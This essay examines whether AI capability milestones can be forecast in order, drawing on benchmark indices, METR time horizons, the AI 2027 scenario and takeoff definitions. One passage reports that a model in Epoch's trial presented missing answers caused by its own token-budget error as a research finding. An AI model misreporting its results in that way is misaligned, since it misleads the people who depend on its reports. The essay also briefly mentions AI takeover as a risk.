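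The Epoch Capabilities Index is a continuously updated version of this work. According to Epoch AI, it covers 41 benchmarks and now uses Bayesian statistics to represent uncertainty. Each benchmark has a fitted curve that converts a value on the index into an expected score. The predicted order of arrival is the order in which these curves reach the forecaster's chosen score. For example, Ho and colleagues found that the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath is much more difficult than a test of visual physics, so models should pass the physics test first.

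The estimates are worst for the benchmarks that matter most to a forecaster. Few models have done well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so nearly all the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. If every model scores zero on two benchmarks, the scores provide no information about which one AI will master first.

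### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. This avoids the flat-curve problem, because researchers can time people on tasks that no machine can do yet.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it can complete on its own half the time. The tasks come from three collections and range from one-second computer operations to machine learning research that takes a person 16 hours. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task around eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the time a person takes as the measure of difficulty, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

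The predicted order is short tasks before long ones. METR found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. Going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, which would take 21 months at the slower pace and 12 at the faster, but the order is the same at either pace.

The horizons are very imprecise. In a note on their limitations, METR (2026) estimates the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. This imprecision makes it harder to predict when capabilities will arrive, but not necessarily in what order, since an error in a model's horizon shifts the predictions for short and long tasks in the same direction.

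Having too few tasks is a bigger problem for forecasting the order. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' horizons were between one and four hours in 2025, and that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. If a model succeeds at half of 14 tasks, the margin of error on its success rate is about 26 percentage points either way. The results therefore can't reliably show that four-hour tasks are harder for AI than one-hour tasks, and ranking them by length relies mostly on the pattern across the full range of task lengths.

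METR's tasks also come with everything a newcomer would need to know. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the horizon to what a new hire or remote contractor could do, rather than an employee who knows the background. If a two-hour job depends on years of familiarity with a company, AI may become able to do it much later than its length suggests.

METR's measure and Epoch AI's index rank models similarly. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known horizons to fit a line relating ability to the logarithm of the horizon, and tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variance, against a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two measures of progress will tend to rise together, which makes this result less impressive than it sounds. The result is also about the order of models, and two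 scales could rank every model identically but still lead to different predictions about which task AI will master next.

### How well does one number fit?

If a single number described each model's ability, it would predict the model's score on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues' single-scale framework explained, on average, 71% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. The researchers had already used these scores to fit the framework, so the figures probably overstate its accuracy a little, but a single scale still captures much of the variation.

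Part of the remainder follows a pattern in which Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software and worse at a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham, also of Epoch AI, who analyzed nearly the same data and found that two components explain most of the variance. The first is general ability, and the second, which Burnham calls "Claudiness", is strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics.

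The same thing happened with the models of autumn 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model scored 166 on the overall index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Both gaps are small. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1's overall score was 166 by late October, so adding new results can change a model's score by as much as the original overall gap between the two models.

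A milestone arrives when any model reaches it, so specialisation by labs affects the order of arrival. If one lab concentrates on code and another on images, when their best models reach a coding milestone and a visual milestone may have little to do with where the two tasks lie on a common scale of difficulty.

Time horizons differ widely between domains. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but starting from different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. With a doubling time of four to seven months, closing a hundredfold gap takes two to four years. Two tasks that take a person equally long could therefore become feasible for AI years apart if they belong to different domains.

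*Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives an example from 2025. OSWorld's simple computer tasks take people a median of 112 seconds. The best AI systems completed a little over 40% of them, compared with about 73% for people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of 59 minutes on METR's tasks, so an AI could do an hour of programming about as reliably as two minutes of clicking through menus. The time people take to complete a task seems to be a reasonable guide to order within programming, but it was badly wrong for this cross-domain pair.

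### Tied on the index, far apart at work

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were nearly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI also tested them on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%, and that neither met the standard.

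*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round, the leading models of October did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a discovery about the models it was testing. An ordinary benchmark would seldom catch a mistake like this, because the person who writes the benchmark has already set up the experiment.

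That round used only 11 tasks, so one or two odd results can shift an average by several points. Even so, the 17-point gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that two models with the same index value are equally close to being able to do a researcher's job.

Other tests rank the same two models in opposite orders. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often AI agents completed real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, well enough for a paying client. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of them and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. But in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a test that requires repeatedly looking back at an image, GPT-5.5 solved nine of the 85 problems and Fable 5 solved three, while people averaged 96%.

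Nine against three could easily be luck. A more informative result from the same exam is that the six models tested mostly solved different problems. If the problems lay on a single scale of difficulty, the few a weak model solves should be the easy ones, and stronger models should solve them too.

### Easy for people, hard for machines

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy and models sometimes get wrong. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, mostly because models misjudged positions or miscounted objects.

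That figure needs some context, because 58% of the questions include an image. Even if every other error occurred on the text-only questions, the rate of perception errors on the image questions would be about twice the rate of other errors on the text-only ones. The top five models also made few errors, answering 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the writer and professor Mollick (2026) says that the unevenness of the newest Claude models is no longer about simple errors. That seems fair for most everyday use, but on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a harder visual test limited to questions that people can solve, the best of eight models solved only 65.6% of questions within three tries.

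The comparison with people matters more for predicting order:

| Type of question | People's accuracy | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 76% | 98% |
| Vision | 84% | 83% |

Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Someone who ranked these categories by how hard they feel would therefore roughly reverse their order of difficulty for the models.

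The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions probably exaggerates this. They kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it. Where models are strong, as in deduction, a question that one of them fails is likely to be unusually tricky, and so harder for people too. In vision, models fail even ordinary questions. The human scores also include questions that the researchers later dropped, so people and models answered partly different sets.

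One result favours using data over judgment even within a category. Each question has three close variants, which the researchers wrote to be equally difficult. Where several models failed on the same group of four, they tended to get the same variant wrong. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed one version but had hardly any trouble with the other three. The researchers hadn't meant that version to be harder, and only the test results revealed that it was harder for the models.

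The required level of reliability affects the ranking here, as it did for tasks X, Y and Z. Nearly every model could get at least one answer right in each group of four questions. When Kelly and colleagues required four correct answers in a row on all four versions, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90% of the vision groups and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 62%. The two models were almost level on Epoch AI's index, but Astra was 28 points ahead on reliable vision and Fable was 17 points ahead on office work.

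### Abilities that nobody tests

A benchmark needs many questions, an easy way to mark the answers, and models that can attempt it. Wiring a house meets none of these requirements, so that milestone is not on Epoch AI's index. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks fall far short of covering all economically useful tasks, and that their own collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. What counts as "general ability" also depends on which benchmarks are in the collection. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight, even though no model has answered a new question.

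Benchmarks also tend to cover a narrow band of difficulty. People write new ones to be hard for current models and lose interest once the models pass. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. At the hard end, a test on which every model scores zero can't show which model is best. Erdil noted in 2025 that good benchmarks for robotics and remote work didn't exist. If they had, he said, systems would have scored so badly that extending the trend in a straight line could have put success decades or centuries away, a forecast he thought absurd.

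A forecaster can try to fill the gaps with a benchmark that resembles the milestone, but choosing one requires the judgment that the data were meant to replace. The time a task takes humans seems a more promising measure because it applies to any task a person can finish, but it can misrank physical work, and METR doesn't use it there. The 2023 survey included both wiring a house, which takes an electrician days or weeks, and solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to do in decades. Ranking by time puts the wiring first, as the surveyed researchers did, but machines seem to have solved the mathematics first.

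Direct comparisons of benchmark data and judgment are rare. The AI Digest survey for 2025 allows a small one, in which forecasters ranked four benchmarks no better than someone who copied the benchmarks' order at the start of the survey.

A proper test would record Epoch AI's difficulty estimates on a given day and use them to rank the benchmarks on which no model had yet scored 50%. Forecasters would rank the same benchmarks, and researchers would later compare both rankings with the order in which models reached 50%. Nobody seems to have done this. Epoch's estimates would probably do well on benchmarks where models already score 10% or 20%, and might do no better than guessing where models score zero.

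### Can a new method skip a step?

AI can do some tasks before it can do others that people find easier. In 2026, models were proving research theorems while some of them still miscounted coffee mugs, and Deep Blue had won at chess without being able to explain checkmate. People expected AI to count objects in a picture before it proved theorems only because children learn to count long before they learn mathematics. Ranking tasks on a single scale of difficulty makes the easier ones look like steps toward the harder ones, because a model that can do a hard task on the scale can almost always do the easier ones.

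New methods can also change how hard tasks are relative to each other. The recent example is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' progress on their scale had roughly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 a year, and that a forecast made that September from the existing trend would have been slightly too low. A faster pace by itself doesn't affect the order. But reasoning didn't speed up everything equally, as Kelly and colleagues discovered when they varied how long Google's Gemini 4 Carbon could think. The figures are the share of question groups that it answered with complete reliability:

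| Type of question | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

The model was more reliable at vision than at mathematics when it had little time to think, but far more reliable at mathematics than at vision when it had more time. A difficulty ranking based on models that answer quickly would have put the two in the wrong order for models that reason.

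GPT-6 Astra was less affected, losing only 2.5 points across the whole exam at low effort. Still, these figures show that a task's difficulty, as item response theory measures it, partly reflects the methods in use when the models were tested. The index can register a new method only after models that use it have been scored. The exam contains only easy questions, so the figures don't show how much reasoning helps with hard ones.

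When one task is a step in another, as handling cable is in wiring a house, no method can skip it. For other pairs of tasks, a consistent order among past models is evidence about the next few models built in a similar way, but much weaker evidence about models built differently. For example, a training method that suddenly made robots good with their hands could bring forward laundry, LEGO and wiring together, and no existing score on a mathematics or coding benchmark would have predicted it.

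## Do detailed scenarios get the sequence right when the pace is wrong?

Benchmark trends cover only abilities that somebody tests. A detailed scenario also covers money, politics and public opinion, and puts them all in order. *AI 2027* is the most useful scenario to check because its authors grade the pace of events separately from their content. It follows an invented American company called OpenBrain:

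- Mid-2025: AI agents can order food or edit a spreadsheet, but are unreliable.
- Late 2025: OpenBrain has a model that is especially good at helping with AI research.
- Early 2026: AI automates much of the company's coding.
- Mid-2026: China brings its AI projects together and makes computing power a priority.
- Early 2027: AI programs better than the best humans.
- Rest of 2027: AI outperforms the best AI researchers, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

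The milestones' definitions fix most of the scenario's order for 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a "superhuman AI researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system would almost have to be competent at programming. The next milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, including AI research. The scenario could more easily be wrong about where these milestones fall relative to other things, such as revenue, computer security and China's response.

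### How the authors grade the pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, give each measurable forecast a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means the measure moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall figure at about 0.65, and a preliminary analysis in July raised it to about 0.75. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 0.7 to 0.9 in August 2026.

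Dividing the scenario's waiting times by a multiplier gives adjusted dates. The scenario goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 32 months after its publication in April 2025. With a multiplier of 0.65, the wait becomes 32 to 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, as Lifland and Kokotajlo report. They then allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moves the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

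This calculation changes the dates of events but not their order, so it can't show whether the order is wrong. To check the order, the authors compare the scenario with what has happened and ask whether things are roughly on track or heading in a different direction. They judged most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace. Agents did appear and struggle to find users, while coding agents became popular with programmers.

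Lifland and Kokotajlo also found some misses. Their scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the leading American companies were within about two months of one another. AI helped a lot with coding but less with other parts of AI research. Some of the successes were easy, and they acknowledge that their description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. They were grading their own work, and none of the scenario's big milestones had come due by February 2026, so "on pace" was fairly weak evidence about the sequence as a whole.

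In August, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, considered the early 2026 section on coding automation "very on-point" but the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. China seemed not to have consolidated its projects, although the best Chinese models were about seven months behind, close to the six in the scenario. OpenBrain also had better security at this point than real companies seem to have. It could keep out well-resourced criminal groups, whereas the AI Futures Project doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI are secure against today's AI agents. Coding automation therefore arrived roughly on time, but apparently without the Chinese consolidation or the level of security that the scenario had predicted alongside it.

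### Did everything slow down together?

If one multiplier fitted every measure, the scenario's order would survive any error in its pace. The shared-speed model makes the same assumption when it lets a common factor cancel. But the individual forecasts for 2025 moved at very different speeds:

| Measure | *AI 2027* forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
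| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Length of coding tasks that AI can do | Two versions of the forecast curve | 1.04 times the pace of one, 0.66 times the pace of the other |

SWE-bench scores rose by only about a fifth of the expected gain, while revenue was slightly ahead of expectations. There are two figures for coding tasks because the original graph contained an error. Progress looks slow against the published curve but normal against a typical run of the intended model.

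An overall multiplier therefore depends on which forecasts are included and how they are averaged. Seven of the 15 forecasts that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The mean across individual forecasts is 0.75 and the median is 0.84, but they preferred to average over categories so that computing power wouldn't dominate, which gives 0.58 to 0.66. For the August update, they dropped the old benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, including SWE-bench. It had been one of the slowest measures, so its removal may account for some of the apparent improvement since February.

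Revenue has since moved further from the other measures. A co-author of the scenario wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts that it was more clearly ahead of the forecast than when the forecast was first graded. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The survey the forecasters had chosen to track public concern about AI showed no progress. They call this their biggest error, though they suspect they picked a bad survey.

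Other forecasters have made similar mistakes. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra found that her forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The AI Digest respondents also badly underestimated revenue. A forecast sequence that mixes technical and commercial milestones therefore seems especially likely to be in the wrong order.

Technical milestones don't share a single speed either. In January 2026 Cotra chose two tasks in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and about 20% for the harder one. She scored them in August for Planned Obsolescence (2026):

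| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old: done | *Slay the Spire 2*, near the level of a top player: not done |
| Logistics | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding with 100 guests: far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film: close | A film fit for a festival: not done |
| Making games | A two-hour visual novel: probably done | A very good ten-hour adventure: not done |
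| Mathematics | The hardest Olympiad problem: done | A paper for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

Cotra thinks milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics well ahead, games a bit ahead, and logistics and video on track. Her forecasts share a deadline, so they can also be read as a ranking. If the four tasks marked as done or probably done count as arrivals and the other six don't, she ordered 12 of the 24 pairs correctly, tied on ten and got two wrong, for a concordance of 0.71. Both wrong pairs involve the mathematics paper, which came before the birthday party and the four-minute film although she had ranked it behind both.

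### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

The most important quantity in *AI 2027* is how much AI speeds up AI research. In August 2026 it was one of the measures furthest behind schedule, but by November it was ahead.

The August grade was poor because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping at the start of the scenario, so even a normal rate of improvement left the speed-up from AI well short of the forecast. Estimates of that speed-up also varied widely. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of about 4 times in April. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written that spring, put the speed-up for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times.

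In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the old rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was under 4% in even their most aggressive model-based forecast.

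The forecast dates have moved a lot during 2026. One milestone, Automated Coder, is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median forecast for it moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. By November, both expected even the superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. The expected order of the milestones stayed the same, but the definitions left little room for it to change.

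Readers have complained that the Automated Coder milestone is too vague and that no company will really face the choice it describes. One of the authors accepted this on the AI Futures Project blog but said he knew of nothing better. The same discussion shows that two experts understood the milestone very differently. Kokotajlo thought an AI would need to complete tasks that take a person about a year, with 80% reliability, while Lifland's figure was 125 years. In their model, switching from one figure to the other moves the date by only 14 months, because they expect task lengths to be growing very quickly by then.

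### Two older sequences

In July 2024 OpenAI told its staff that it expected AI to pass through five levels: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as someone with a doctorate, agents that can act for days on a user's behalf, "innovators" that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of an organisation. Chatbots already existed, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September, so the second level was a very short-range forecast.

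Whether agents or innovators came first depends on how strictly one defines them. In May 2025, when agents could rarely be trusted to work alone for a day, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain matrices in fewer steps. If that counts as invention, innovators (the fourth level) came before agents (the third). If invention requires something like the mathematics of 2026, the two came in the expected order or close together. The fifth level, AI that can do the work of a whole company, still seems to lie ahead, since in November the best models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for a single employee.

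Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* highly praises its accuracy but lists some mistakes. (The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge.) Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict exports of chips to China in the middle of 2024, and AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022, the restrictions in October and the Diplomacy program in November. Kokotajlo had the order right, but the restrictions came more than a year and a half earlier than he expected, and the Diplomacy program more than two years earlier.

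That is weak support for the idea that a forecast can get the order right when its pace is wrong, since the two events were only six weeks apart and could easily have happened in the opposite order. Chip policy doesn't depend on board games, so they probably didn't come early for the same reason. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen, and adjusting the pace of the forecast can't correct that error.

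### AI research first, or the wider economy?

The main open dispute about order is whether AI will take over AI research before most other work. In *AI 2027*, AI research comes first, partly because the company OpenBrain chooses to train its models for that work to stay ahead of American and Chinese rivals. Each gain speeds up its research and helps it build the next model sooner.

Cotra's scheme of adequacy, parity and supremacy also puts AI research first. In her 2026 Planned Obsolescence essay setting out the scheme, she thought AI research was close to adequacy but probably not there yet. She expected that if all the humans vanished, the agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She guessed that adequacy would come in the next couple of years and parity a couple of years after that. Parity would in effect give the field millions of researchers instead of thousands,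 so supremacy might take only one more year.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued against this picture in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They think people overrate research as a source of economic growth. Most of the economy's work is ordinary labour, so AI that can do ordinary labour would be worth far more. They also think a researcher's job takes more than abstract reasoning, because researchers have to carry out long projects, use equipment, make judgments about messy situations and cooperate with other people. By the time AI can do all this, it should be able to do most other jobs too, and companies would already be using it in those jobs.

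Their first argument is about the value of broad automation, which could be worth more than automated research and still come later. Only their second argument, about order, conflicts with Cotra and the AI Futures Project. It has some support from the 2023 survey, in which AI researchers expected machines to replace truck drivers and shop staff well before they replaced AI researchers.

AI research is easier to automate than most other research because almost all of it happens on computers, much of it is programming, and the people who build the models understand the job well. Chemistry lacks these advantages. But AI research could still include some activity that AI can't do, which would then limit the speed of everything else. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* notes that AI research runs 2,500 times faster by the end of *AI 2027* than it would without AI, and calls for more detail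 in the scenario about which activities make up the research.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence from 2026 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 staff and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

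The result depends on the method of analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, but is less sure how much of it AI explains, and thinks other factors contributed in late 2025.

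Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that nothing had changed except one jump with Claude Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

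In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress requires researchers' own contribution to speed up by much more. (She works at METR but wasn't part of the project.) Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms, and researchers improve only the algorithms. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from algorithms, so they have to improve three times as fast.

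Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments, and experiments need chips. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally,

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same chips, going three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and gets a range of about four to nine. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so she guesses the speed-up is now around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

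The squaring makes this estimate very sensitive to METR's figure. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation implies that algorithms improve 1.8 times as fast and labour is a little over three times as productive. At 1.1, the lowest of METR's estimates, labour is about 1.4 times as productive, which would be useful but far less than a team of automated researchers would add.

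METR's result still surprised people who follow this closely. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

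### Which side does this favour?

The evidence favours AI research coming first if the question is where AI is already making the biggest difference. A company where AI has doubled the pace of progress has changed more than the economy as a whole, where most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on employment or output by now. But some of that lead comes from faster adoption. AI companies are the most enthusiastic users of AI and can adopt a model before anyone else has seen it, while hospitals and shops may take years to adopt one.

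The case is much weaker for feasibility. METR's measurements cover well-specified tasks, while Erdil and Barnett's argument concerns the parts of the job that are not well specified. Epoch AI tried models on its own research in the autumn and found them worse at open-ended work than at clearly defined tasks. The August update from the AI Futures Project, however, mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. But those results also come from tasks with verifiable answers. AI can make researchers several times as productive without being able to replace them, and nobody has shown that it will be able to replace AI researchers before it can replace accountants.

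The gap between the two milestones may also be short. In November Lifland and colleagues all expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. On that forecast, the AI researcher comes first by perhaps a few months, which leaves little time for any plan that depends on the order. Both milestones are also so loosely defined that disagreement over whether either had arrived could last longer than the gap.

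The prediction that research comes before production looks safer for physical work, because robots have to be built. The slow progress on laundry and wiring is consistent with that order.

Even if AI research is automated first, most people may see other work automated before it. Anyone can notice when a company replaces its call centre, but automated research happens inside a few laboratories, on models that the public can't use. Cotra expects even insiders to miss the moment when AI systems become adequate for research, because nobody would hand it over to systems that could only just manage it.

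## Which decisions depend on the order, and can the order be changed?

The order in which AI capabilities arrive affects which problems people should prepare for now. If AI automates AI research while the rest of the economy looks much as it does today, governments will have to deal with very advanced systems using today's laws and institutions. If AI takes over ordinary work first, governments will have had some practice with AI agents before very advanced systems arrive, but they may also be dealing with mass unemployment.

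### Three possible paths

Forethought compares three hypothetical paths to show how much the order could matter. The paths describe large changes in society, which depend on adoption as well as on what AI can do.

| Path | What happens first | What this makes worth doing now |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid improvement | Prepare to automate safety research; prepare for a coordinated slowdown |
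| Turbocharged economy | AI agents drive growth in many industries, make some people enormously rich and put many others out of work | Learn to direct huge amounts of automated labour to good purposes; plan for governments that can't keep up with companies |
| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate | Lay the groundwork for ambitious cooperation; guard against AI assistants that mislead their users |

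The path also affects which plans are realistic. A policy that needs strong political support may be hopeless on the silent path, where AGI arrives in a world much like ours. It has a better chance in the turbocharged economy, because AI would be a much bigger political issue by then. On the silent path, people can leave most other problems until superintelligent AI can help. On the epistemics path, it would be a mistake to plan as if committees and newspapers will still reach conclusions the way they do today.

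Forethought's claim that the order is at least as useful to planners as the timeline seems only partly right. A planner who knew only that AGI would arrive in 2035 wouldn't know whether to spend the next few years on safety research or unemployment insurance. If they knew only the order, they could choose between the two but couldn't tell whether a ten-year project would finish in time. Some measures, such as better computer security, would help whatever the order or timeline, so people can start on them without knowing either.

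Forethought also sees reasons to focus on whichever changes come first. Only people working now can prepare for them, while later changes will probably get more attention and perhaps a great deal of AI labour. Early changes are also easier to predict. But they tend to be smaller, and some later changes need long preparation, so Forethought doesn't conclude that everyone should work on the earliest.

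### Does only the most advanced AI matter?

Forethought argues that ignoring the changes AI makes before AGI, on the grounds that AGI and its successors matter far more, is in effect a bet on the silent path. On the other two paths, AGI arrives in a world that earlier AI has already changed, and preparations designed for today's world may no longer fit.

Two beliefs could justify the bet. One is that AI will advance too quickly for weaker systems to spread and change much before AGI. The other is that work aimed at the silent path achieves more, because few other people would be paying attention and the strategic situation is fairly predictable.

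Forethought finds neither belief convincing. Against the first, it argues that technologies rarely improve in large jumps, that existing AI seems close to being able to cause major changes, and that about a billion people were using chatbots every week within roughly three years of ChatGPT's release. On the second, it finds the interventions proposed for the silent path often underwhelming, though it admits that this judgment is subjective.

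The first belief has become more plausible since Forethought published its argument in December 2025. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic has come before any large change in the wider economy. This is closer to the silent path than to the turbocharged economy, though the match isn't perfect, because AI has already had more than modest effects on mathematics and computer security. But if only months separate automated AI research from AI that can do most office work, weaker systems will have little time to change the economy first.

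### Slow takeoff as a claim about order

A similar disagreement is about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from little influence on the world to overwhelming influence. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last, as AI Impacts explains. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

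In 2018 Paul Christiano suggested defining takeoff speed by the order of two events. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the roughly normal rate of 3% a year, doubling takes 23 years.

Suppose growth is 3% one year and then doubles annually, to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48%, 96% and 192%. Over the four years from 6% to 48%, output grows 2.2-fold. Output first doubles within a single calendar year two years later, when growth is 192%. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, although it takes only six years to go from ordinary growth to nearly tripling output in a year. If growth had stayed at 3% and then jumped straight to 192%, the takeoff would have been fast.

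The usual argument for expecting a slow takeoff is that a cruder version of a technology is easier to build and already nearly as useful, so weaker AI should transform the economy before stronger AI exists. Nuclear weapons are the best-known exception. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 57% chance that the four-year doubling of world output will come first. They gave a 43% chance of a four-year doubling before 2050 on a separate question, WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020). The two forecasts are compatible because the question about order has no 2050 deadline.

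Output is an awkward measure, however. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but accounts for only a small part of the economy until it is nearly transformative. Output then barely speeds up until the last moment, so the takeoff counts as fast even though the technology advanced slowly. It is also possible that neither doubling will happen. Some people expect advanced AI to take control, or kill everyone, while the economy is still growing at about 5% a year. Christiano's definition makes the disagreement about order precise, but it measures adoption, and people who worry about takeoff often care more about what AI can do.

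### Speeding up protective technologies

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, set out the classic proposal for changing the order in which technologies arrive, which he called differential technological development. He argued that no ban can fully prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps their order. He therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies.

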